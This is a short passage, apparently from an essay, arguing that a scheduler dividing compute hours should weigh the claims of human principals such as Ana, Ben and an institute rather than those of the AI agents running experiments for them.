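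These positions are partly compatible, because a designer who counts only human claims must still find out how to divide the hours among humans. For a scheduler whose agents run experiments on request, it seems most defensible to count principals, not agents, and let well-informed spectators judge between them. There is little reason to think such agents can be badly off, so the case against this approach is weakest for them. It is strongest for any system that shows serious signs of being able to suffer.

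The remaining difficulty is the agent that follows a standing instruction. If the institute will use the agent's results, the institute is its principal, and the agent's job should compete with Ana's and Ben's as work for the institute. If nobody will use the results, the agent should get only the hours that nobody else wants.
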